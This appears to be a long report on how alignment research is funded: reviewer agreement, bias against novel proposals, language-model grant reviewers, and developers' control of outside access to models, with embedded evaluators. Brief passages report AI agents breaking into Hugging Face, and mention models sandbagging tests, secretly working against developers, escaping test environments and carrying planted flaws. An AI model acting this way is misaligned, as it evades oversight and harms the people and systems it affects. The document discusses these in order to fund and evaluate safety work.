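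*Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) estimates how many winning proposals are mistakes, meaning they would not have won if reviewers could measure quality perfectly. When a funder accepts 5% of proposals and uses two reviewers with a reliability of 0.14, about 75% of the winners are mistakes. When it accepts 51% and uses more than four reviewers with a reliability of 0.37, about 18% are. SFF funded 88 of roughly 120 proposals in 2025, so luck probably affected the size of its grants more than it affected who got one.

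### The problem with studying only strong proposals

NIH eventually funded all 25 applications in the 2018 study. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee argue that samples like this one push measured agreement towards zero.

Suppose someone sees only proposals A, B and C from the invented table. Their averages have a variance of 1.0, which is exactly what reviewer disagreement alone would produce, so the reliability is 0. These three proposals are too similar for their differences to stand out, even though the reviewers are no less consistent than before.

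The same thing happens with real scores. Erosheva and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.37 for a single reviewer across all 72 applications to a biomedical programme. When they included only the top fifth or fewer, an estimate of zero became quite plausible. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, cite an analysis that found reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.64 for several reviewers together, using the full range of applications from two sources.

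The objection refutes the claim that reviewers don't agree at all, but agreement is still fairly low in broader samples. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists review 48 proposals, half of which NIH had initially rejected. Three reviewers together had a reliability of only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12. This sample was still somewhat restricted, because NIH later funded revised versions of the rejected proposals.

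The largest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, and that of the average of all reviews for an application was between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. But *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement in a large European grant scheme, even before reviewers talked to each other.

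Reviewers seem much better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best-scoring ones. This is a serious problem for alignment funders if most of their difficult choices are between good projects. The low agreement on strong applications may be partly due to the task. Erosheva and colleagues point out that reviewers who have to score everything from terrible to superb aren't concentrating on small differences at the top. They might do better if a funder gave them only strong proposals to compare directly.

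It is unclear how well these results apply to program officers, who can spend months on a grant and interview the applicants. In the Norwegian data, reviewers with more responsibility for an application disagreed about 6% less than others, but subject specialists disagreed about 15% more, perhaps because they noticed more debatable points. Coefficient gets little benefit from averaging across reviewers, since a typical grant needs only one main investigator and one other person's approval.

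### Evidence from machine-learning conferences

Most technical alignment research belongs to machine learning, and conferences in that field have tested how far reviewers agree. NeurIPS, one of the largest, sent some papers to two separate committees, first in 2014 and again in 2021. In the 2021 experiment, which covered 882 papers, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion barely increased agreement between the committees.

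Another large conference, ICLR, publishes its reviewers' scores. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimate in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that the correlation between two first-round reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for the 2027 one, which has 40,458 papers. They simulated the 2027 conference twice with different reviewers, accepting 32% of papers based on first-round scores. Only 47% of the papers accepted the first time were accepted the second time. A paper in the top tenth had a one-in-four chance of rejection, up from one in eight in 2023.

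The variance among a paper's scores fell slightly from 2023 to 2025, so reviewers had not become more erratic by 2025. But the variance between papers fell by a third because fewer papers got clearly high scores. As in the invented table, reviewers found it harder to tell apart submissions that were close in quality, but here the whole pool had changed, not just a researcher's sample. In 2027 ICLR also had fewer reviews per paper and a coarser scoring scale, and in the simulation these explain most of that year's decline. Alignment funders could have the same trouble if the field's growth brings them many more respectable proposals and only a few more outstanding ones.

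At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied to their reviews and reviewers discussed the papers. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar changes in scores without adding any new information about the papers. In the simulation, agreement rose, but the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies can correct a reviewer's mistakes, so discussion may still help overall, but a funder can't tell from rising agreement alone that its choices have improved.

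### Language models as reviewers

Funders have begun to use language models to reduce this work. La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses one to flag weak proposals, and rejects a flagged proposal early only if two human reviewers also consider it weak.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested several open-weight models on 142 fellowship applications that the Swedish Medical Research Council received in 1994. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores and 0.34 with each other. The best model reached a correlation of 0.33 with the experts after reading only titles and summaries. That is a little over half the correlation between human reviewers.

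If the models' scores were correlated only because they all tracked the quality that the experts saw, the correlation should be about 0.22 × 0.22, or 0.05. Allowing for errors in the experts' scores would raise this somewhat, but probably not to 0.34. The models' scores therefore seem to share an influence that the experts' scores don't. They could all reflect strengths that the experts missed, or a common bias toward a certain style of writing.

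People may also adopt a model's opinions. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used 35 applications to a nonprofit foundation to test a system that drafts grant reviews. Agreement between the system and reviewers who had never seen its drafts was 0.29, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.58 when reviewers read the drafts before scoring. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first is for whole applications and the second is for separate criteria such as the budget. But on the four criteria that applied to every application, agreement with reviewers who hadn't seen the drafts was still only 0.29 to 0.42. The drafts may have helped reviewers find evidence they would have missed, or reviewers may have deferred to them.

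The system also overrated proposals, scoring them an average of 0.57 points higher on a five-point scale than the original reviewers did. If only one foundation used such a system, the errors would affect only its own grants, but ten funders using the same model could all overrate the same proposals instead of making different mistakes. The AI summaries that SFF's recommenders reportedly relied on may already cause a mild version of this problem.

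Neither Sandström and Thelwall nor Varapaev and colleagues measured what happens when several funders rely on one model. The closest evidence is the correlation of 0.34 between different models, and two funders using the same model would probably see much more overlap. Someone could test this by giving several funders' reviewers the same applications, with the model's draft included for only some of the reviewers. If the funders' choices were more alike with the draft, independent experts could check whether the extra agreement was on good projects.

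### When one reviewer's quirks affect a whole portfolio

If a single reviewer's reliability is between 0.2 and 0.3, most of the variation in that person's scores has little to do with qualities that other reviewers recognise. Some of this variation is temporary. Schmaling and Gallo had 83 reviewers score the same short proposal summaries twice, two weeks apart. The reviewers' agreement with their own earlier scores averaged between 0.31 and 0.52, depending on the summary. The mistakes an officer makes from being tired one day and enthusiastic the next will partly cancel out over 20 grants.

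Lasting preferences don't cancel out. An officer who overrates projects that promise quick experimental results will do so in interpretability, theory and verification alike.

Reviewers' lasting preferences could matter more than is suggested by Hesselberg and colleagues' finding that stable differences between reviewers explain only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. This figure mainly reflects whether some reviewers stray further from their colleagues than others do, whatever they are reviewing. It would largely miss the difference between two reviewers who stray equally far, one because they prefer experiments and the other because they prefer theory. Most such differences would be included in the 24.1% attributed to particular applications or the 55.2% left unexplained.

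Reviewers may also share biases. In the study by Forscher and colleagues, reviewers agreed most about the investigator's quality, possibly because publications and past grants are easy to count. They agreed much less about a project's significance, for which it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. Several alignment funders could therefore agree on a project mainly because its leader has an impressive record. If they put too much weight on records, they will all make the same mistake. A shared dislike of unfamiliar ideas would have a similar effect.

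Coefficient could look for an officer's lasting preferences by giving a colleague a sample of proposals the officer had approved or rejected, without revealing the decisions. Disagreements scattered across unrelated projects would probably be noise. If most of them concerned one type of work, the officer's taste would be a more likely explanation, and Coefficient would have reason to recheck that officer's other grants of the same type.

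## Whether reviewers mark down unfamiliar work

Asking more reviewers averages out their random disagreements, but not a bias they all share. Suppose a theory proposal deserves 7 out of 10 and an interpretability proposal deserves 6.5, and each reviewer's score is off by a random amount, typically 1.7 points. The theory proposal gets the higher average score 58% of the time with one reviewer each, 73% with nine and 98% with a hundred. Now suppose every reviewer also takes a point off the theory proposal because the approach is unfamiliar. Its chance of getting the higher score then falls as the funder adds reviewers, from 42% with one each to 27% with nine and 2% with a hundred.

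Adding funders also helps less when they share a dislike of unfamiliar work. If five funders each have a 60% chance of rejecting a good project, and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will reject it 8% of the time. If the shared dislike raises each funder's chance to 90%, all five will reject it 59% of the time.

### New ideas and harsh experts

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) reports the most direct experiment. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with a US medical school on a call for research ideas about hormone-related diseases, which attracted 150 proposals. Each of 142 researchers then scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing them.

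A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues calculated the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in about 21 million published articles. An equivalent in alignment might be the first proposal to combine interpretability with auction theory. The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for topic, the author's record and features such as length. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this drop. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised scores.

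The size of the penalty is uncertain, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. The adjustments also required information about authors that was available for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Without adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues tried many combinations of adjustments and found that adding more generally made the penalty larger, which they take as a sign that they hadn't missed some flaw in the novel proposals. That is reasonable, but a result that depends so much on adjustments is weaker than one visible in the raw scores.

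Boudreau and colleagues' other main result doesn't have this problem, because they assigned reviewers at random. They compared each proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers, and found that reviewers were harsher on work close to their own. The closest reviewers gave scores about a point lower than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more of a proposal's flaws.

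Reviewers may therefore give generous scores to work that is new to them but well established elsewhere, and low scores to work that is new to everybody. If this holds in alignment, a funder whose reviewers all come from interpretability might score ordinary interpretability work too low and ordinary theory work too high. Recruiting reviewers from more fields would help correct this, but it wouldn't help an idea that is new to all of them.

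### When reviewers see each other's scores

Discussion could add to the problem if criticism is more persuasive than praise. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two medical grant competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a made-up range of scores attributed to other reviewers and could then change their own score.

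Compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points, on scales of 8 or 9 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Gender, seniority and self-rated expertise made no clear difference to the average change. Reviewers who saw lower scores tended to explain their decisions by citing new faults in the proposal, while those who saw higher or similar scores more often wrote that they were confident in their judgement.

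The comparison isn't quite fair, because reviewers who start with a very high score can only see lower ones. Among middling scores, where reviewers could have seen higher or lower ones, the average cut was 0.63 and the average rise was 0.56. Comparing only reviewers who started from the same score widened the gap again, to 0.66 against 0.50. Criticism probably has more influence than praise, but perhaps not by much.

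Even so, the revisions could change which proposals win. In 160 cases, the invented scores happened to match what other reviewers really thought. Reviewers lowered their own scores in 40 of those cases and raised them in 14. Ranking the proposals by the revised scores would have replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other.

Lane and colleagues argue that discussion favours safe projects because risky ones have more weaknesses for reviewers to find. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how risky or novel the proposals were. A dull proposal with a badly designed experiment also has obvious weaknesses, and reviewers would be right to mark it down after discussing them.

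### Scientists who change direction

The largest body of non-experimental evidence comes from grant renewals at the NIH. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015, 45% of which ended in a renewal. They measured how far scientists had changed direction by counting the keyword pairs in a grant's papers that had not appeared in the same scientist's work over the previous five years.

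The tenth of grants with the biggest changes of direction had a renewal rate 6.9 percentage points lower than the tenth with the smallest. Riskier work also had lower renewal rates on three other measures. The gap was 4.0 points for scientists whose topics stood out from their colleagues', 9.5 for those whose papers included both big successes and failures, and 11.1 for those whose work displaced earlier research instead of building on it. The gaps also tended to be larger for new investigators.

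These are correlations, and Azoulay and Greenblatt could see only grants that had already won funding. They couldn't tell a rejected renewal from one that the scientist never requested. A scientist who has moved to a new topic might prefer to apply for a new grant, which would look like a penalty in their data. They think most scientists apply for renewal, since the renewal rate in their sample was close to the success rate of renewal applications in 2015.

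Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that novelty itself was rewarded, by about as much as risk was penalised. The two teams measured novelty differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the medical school experiment. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere in the previous three years, so a scientist who quickly joined a new trend would score highly. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs that nobody had ever published. NIH reviewers could also see the results of the first grant, whereas the medical school's reviewers had only a plan. Both findings could be true if reviewers like new topics that other scientists have already begun to study and distrust those that nobody has tried.

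A funder can also influence how much risk scientists take after they win a grant. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared NIH grantees with scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which tolerates early failure and gives them a long time to succeed. NIH grants had short review cycles, fixed goals and little tolerance for failure at renewal. According to an MIT article reposted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), the HHMI group was 73 life scientists chosen between 1993 and 1995, and the researchers followed their work until 2006.

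The HHMI scientists published high-impact papers at a much higher rate than NIH scientists with similar records, and they explored more new topics. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". But HHMI chose its scientists for their promise, and comparing them with NIH scientists who had similar records may not account for everything HHMI noticed about them. HHMI's support also differed from an NIH grant in several ways, so it is hard to know how much of the difference in results came from tolerating failure.

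### Is the penalty a mistake?

Reviewers may be right to give new ideas lower scores if most new ideas fail. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule this out. One way to check is to compare the results of funded projects. If reviewers demand more from unusual proposals than from ordinary ones, the unusual ones that get funded should do better on average.

By this test, the NIH may be too cautious. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often, on all four of Azoulay and Greenblatt's measures, although one result reversed after they adjusted for the first grant's output. But in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied 8,715 education awards from the US National Science Foundation and found only weak and inconsistent links between a proposal's novelty and the grantee's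 later publications and citations, which is little sign that reviewers held novel education projects to a higher standard. However, citations are a poor measure of education research meant for teachers, and would be a poor measure of alignment research meant for AI companies.

Wang also cites a review of 105 studies, which concluded that the clearest effect of grant peer review is a bias against innovative work. But in a study of 49 journals, also cited by Wang, reviewers disagreed about equally at every level of novelty. The journal result rules out the idea that novel work splits reviewers into enthusiasts and sceptics, but reviewers could still all be marking it down. If every reviewer takes a point off an unusual paper, the scores fall but the disagreement stays the same. Boudreau and colleagues found this pattern in proposals, where the most novel ones got lower scores that were no more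 spread out than the others.

A funder therefore can't find neglected new ideas just by looking for proposals that divide reviewers. Risk may divide reviewers more than novelty does. In another experiment that Wang cites, 605 reviewers read mock reviews, and their scores varied more when the review described a riskier project.

Some decision-makers seem to like projects that reviewers disagree about. At ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy research, program directors have wide autonomy and don't have to follow outside reviewers' rankings strictly, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Goldstein and Kearney found in the agency's internal records that directors tended to fund proposals that divided experts, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called creative. These choices did not significantly reduce short-term performance.

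This is encouraging for funders that rely on one person's judgement, but short-term performance is a limited test. A project can meet its early targets and still produce nothing useful, and the case for risky research depends on a few large successes that may take decades. The records also don't show how the proposals that the directors turned down would have done.

Scientists may be less cautious than the panels they sit on. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked scientists to choose between projects with different sets of reviewer scores. The scientists typically preferred projects with more disagreement among reviewers, and those who knew most about the topic had the strongest preference for it. If NIH followed these preferences, its marginal decisions would change for 10% of projects. Some of the caution in peer review may therefore come from averaging scores,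 which a funder can easily change, rather than from reviewers' own preferences.

### Which findings apply to alignment grants?

All of this evidence comes from outside alignment, most of it from medicine. Alignment funders also work differently, since Coefficient's program officers often help shape the projects they judge.

The penalty for untried ideas probably carries over from medicine to some extent, because it seems to come from how people generally judge things they have no experience of. It could even be larger in a young field. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that reviewers at machine-learning conferences have no reliable way to check a paper's novelty or importance when they make their decision. An officer assessing a new theory of alignment has the same difficulty, and may not find out for years whether the decision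 was right. But a young field also has fewer settled methods, so its reviewers may be more used to strange proposals.

Coefficient's 2025 call set a high bar for entirely new approaches, which would have much the same effect as a novelty penalty. But Coefficient was also quick to back Tsimerman's plan to bring outside mathematicians into AI safety. An officer who likes an unusual idea can act on it, but no panel will correct a blind spot that a few officers share.

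The finding that experts are harsher on their own field is the least likely to carry over to alignment funding. The medical school hid applicants' names, but alignment funders usually know the applicants and often have friends in common with them. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with a study of NIH committees, whose members knew who had applied. Those committees were more likely to fund people who cited their members' work. An interpretability researcher judging a former colleague's proposal is more like a member of an NIH committee.

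Lane and colleagues' result matters most for SFF and Lightcone Commons, where evaluators can see one another's opinions. A lone enthusiast can get an unusual project funded there, but may lose confidence after reading critical notes from others. Lane's reviewers were anonymous, so the effect could be stronger at SFF when the critic is a respected colleague, or weaker when the enthusiast knows the critic dislikes all projects of that type. The same could happen at Coefficient if an officer consults several outside experts and gives the most negative answer too much weight.

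It's harder to say whether alignment funders penalise changes of direction. Researchers in this field often abandon a method when it disappoints, and funders may welcome this. Open Philanthropy, for example, has requested alternatives to sparse autoencoders. But a researcher who changes direction along with everyone else risks little. A better test would be how funders respond when someone uses an interpretability grant to develop an unpopular theory and then asks for more money.

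Grant length may be a bigger problem. Open Philanthropy expected projects under its 2025 call to last at most two years, which is closer to the NIH's short grant cycles than to HHMI's long ones. A funder that expects dangerous AI within a few years can reasonably refuse to wait a decade for results. But if several funders do the same, slow and unfamiliar work will struggle to get funding from any of them, even if no reviewer is biased against it.

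The ARPA-E evidence is the closest match to Coefficient's system, but ARPA-E's directors had reviewers' scores and could see which proposals experts disagreed about. Coefficient's officers ask for outside opinions when they want them, so they may never learn that someone else strongly supported a proposal they rejected. Collecting a few independent scores on rejected proposals would let them compare their own judgement with that of others, and they would still be free to ignore the scores.

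SFF could measure the novelty penalty with fairly little effort. Its twelve recommenders form about 600 opinions in a round, nearly as many as the 689 scores behind Boudreau and colleagues' estimate. But the recommenders choose who reads what, so a low score for unusual work could reflect who read it. If SFF assigned even half of the proposals at random and kept the recommenders' first opinions, it could compare the scores of proposals that resembled earlier applications with those of proposals that didn't. A single round could probably detect the penalty only if it were large, but SFF runs a round every year and could combine the results.

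## Checking what frontier developers decide for outside researchers

Researchers who win over every reviewer may still be unable to test their work. Suppose Coefficient gives the three researchers from the earlier example $1 million for their interpretability tool. They can hire people and rent computers, but the tool has to read a model's internals. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, usually keep these internals private, so only a developer can let the researchers try the tool on its latest model.

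One company's refusal can hold up several agendas. If five projects each have an 80% chance of getting the access they need, four will get it on average. The chance that none of them gets it is 0.03% if five companies decide independently, but 20% if one company makes a single decision for all five projects.

### What each agenda needs

Outsiders' access to a model ranges from what any customer has to nearly what an employee has. In the table, "weights" are the learned numbers that make up a model, and "checkpoints" are copies of it that the developer saves during training.

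| Level of access | What it allows | Work that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Sending prompts and reading answers | Tests of behaviour; proofs about code the model writes |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further on chosen examples | Planting a hidden flaw to see whether safety training removes it |
| Internal activations | Reading the numbers the model computes as it answers | Most interpretability; estimates of very rare misbehaviour |
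| Weights | Copying, running and altering the whole model | Proofs about the model itself |
| Training data and checkpoints | Seeing what the model learned, and when | Testing theories of how models develop and generalise |
| Staff-like access | Reading internal documents and talking to employees | Checking whether a company's safety measures work in practice |

Interpretability research depends heavily on developers. Proving things about the code a model writes requires only the code, and much theoretical work needs nothing from a developer until somebody wants to test it. A portfolio with all three agendas is therefore less exposed to one company's refusal than a portfolio of three interpretability labs, even if a single donor funds all three agendas.

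Developers can also share a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) or a "helpful-only" version that answers even harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving both to some of the organisations that tested GPT-5. Reading the chain of thought could help testers catch the model deliberately doing badly on a test.

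Testers also need access early enough, but until recently they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo wants to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is sound. It means that some safety questions will stay unanswered however much philanthropists spend on better benchmarks.

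### How developers decide

Anyone who accepts a company's terms can pay to use its released models, but the developer decides who gets deeper access. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are ready for the public. It provides more access "when the evaluations necessitate it", and OpenAI judges when that is. The principles it published in 2025 mention critical safety questions and strict security, but include no scoring system or way to appeal.

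Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. According to excerpts from its contracts, a model's outputs are confidential if the model still isn't public on the planned publication date, so a delayed product launch could delay a research paper. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but that is a long time for a funder who expects dangerous AI within a few years. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or model credits, regardless of their results, though some decline.

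Credits are easier to get than unreleased models. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, inspect and change. Researchers can propose any safety project that the credits could speed up, but the company chooses which projects receive them (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

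Fellowships can give trainees access to models through their mentors. At MATS and similar programmes, a trainee whose mentor works at an AI company will probably study something that interests the mentor, and the company presumably decides which models the trainee can use.

Developers have good reasons to be careful. A helpful-only model could help someone make a biological weapon. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't get them back, and the thief may be able to train away the safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that details of the company's computing power and training are valuable to competitors.

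The security argument for restricting access is strongest for model weights. A researcher could study activations on a company's own computers without copying the weights, so the risk of theft doesn't justify refusing every interpretability project. Security concerns do favour organisations that companies already trust. A researcher with an unusual idea whom companies don't already know might struggle to meet a developer's security requirements even after finding a donor.

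### Research leads and their lists

Research leads at the companies choose what their own safety teams study. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, didn't need an outside funder's approval to turn to practical problems. Leads can also influence outsiders by publishing lists of research they want to see. Anthropic published such a list in 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab included one with its offer of credits.

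The Thinking Machines list has a lot in common with Coefficient's 2025 call for technical research. Both organisations want to test how well something a model has learned survives further training, whether that is a planted flaw put through safety training (Coefficient) or a built-in safeguard put through hostile training (Thinking Machines). Both also want to know when models cheat or deceive the people overseeing them.

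The company's list reflects its own products more closely. Thinking Machines had just released two open-weight models, and several of its topics are about making such models safer to release. These include how to filter dangerous information out of training data without losing too much ordinary science, and whether training can improve a model's ability to defend computers more than its ability to attack them. Coefficient's call was broader, and its grants could pay salaries as well as computing costs.

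A company's list may include problems that outsiders haven't noticed, and the company is more likely to use results it asked for. This partly addresses the worry that AI companies will ignore what philanthropists pay for. But most of the work on both lists depends on dangerous AI resembling today's language models. A project with a Coefficient grant and Thinking Machines credits has two backers who probably both expect that resemblance.

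Research leads and funders may also agree because they have the same fears. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He and a funder with a similar outlook could easily like the same projects, even if they never talk.

### The promise of employee-like access

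In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders far more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Nolan reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September.

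Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The six companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

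Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. It also says that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

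OpenAI named four organisations in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their arrangements differ a lot:

| Organisation | What it will study | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
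| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Six weeks; no publishing about internal-only models |

This is less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

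In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access. But Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs and facilities, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI hope to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027.

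Apollo has similar rights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes permission to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo was saying by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and researchers at Nightingale thought it might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

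Even generous access may not produce evidence that others can use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one. But METR said that much of the removed evidence could be read in more than one way, and funders who plan grants from the report have to trust METR's interpretation. If METR misread the evidence, every funder who relied on the report would repeat the error.

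Most of these evaluators check what a company is doing and don't usually develop new alignment methods, so the three researchers with the interpretability tool wouldn't benefit much unless one of the chosen organisations hired them. Goodfire's work is the closest to theirs. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

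### Who chooses the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI have named six different evaluators between them, and METR is on both lists. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Working with several companies lets METR compare them and notice when one is unusually careless. But if METR's staff habitually overlook one kind of misbehaviour, they could overlook it at every company.

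Frontier developers choose which outside evaluators to let in. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow down. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it. Those criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Accenture, for example, makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has some reason to want the technology to look safe.

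A law could take part of this decision away from the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The independence gained from such a law would depend on whether a regulator chose the evaluators or only required companies to have some.

SFF is trying prize money instead. Manifund reports that SFF has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between frontier developers, in which companies help check one another under independent supervision. The inspections would look for security risks before a model's release, such as a model escaping from its test environment. Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million. Rival companies have technical knowledge that most outsiders lack, and a reason to look for each other's mistakes. But the prize is tiny compared with what these companies are worth, and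 a company that doesn't want inspectors can ignore it.

### When the same company influences money and access

The OpenAI Foundation has ties to OpenAI beyond the shares it owns, although it may appear separate in a table of donors. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience team, which covers AI model safety, biological risks, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in this area.

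The foundation doesn't accept applications from outsiders for AI safety work. It was recruiting a program officer for AI model safety in the autumn. It had also advertised for someone to direct work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind verification, but took the advertisement down, perhaps because it had filled the post or dropped the idea.

A committee of the foundation's board also oversees safety at OpenAI. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can complain to this committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. This could help Transluce, since the committee will see evidence that the public can't. But an interpretability lab that took a foundation grant to study OpenAI's models would depend less on Coefficient and more on OpenAI. It might worry that publishing something embarrassing would hurt its chances of getting another grant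 or further access.

### Working without a developer's permission

Open-weight models are the main alternative. A researcher who has downloaded one can read its activations, retrain it and publish the results without asking permission, and the developer can't take the copy back. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed models, and further behind the models that companies haven't released.

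The delay matters more for some projects than others. The three researchers could build and test most of their tool on an open-weight model, then ask a developer for a short trial on a newer one. But someone studying how a company's largest training run went wrong needs that company's records. Open-weight models are also often released without their training data, which makes them less useful for testing theories about what a model learned from that data. And if every interpretability lab uses the same open-weight model, they may all mistake its quirks for general facts about AI.

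Researchers also need enough computing power. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside experts to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations other than major AI companies had the necessary equipment and skills. The experts' advice changed the final training process, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions, but the experts were still checking an experiment that OpenAI had designed.

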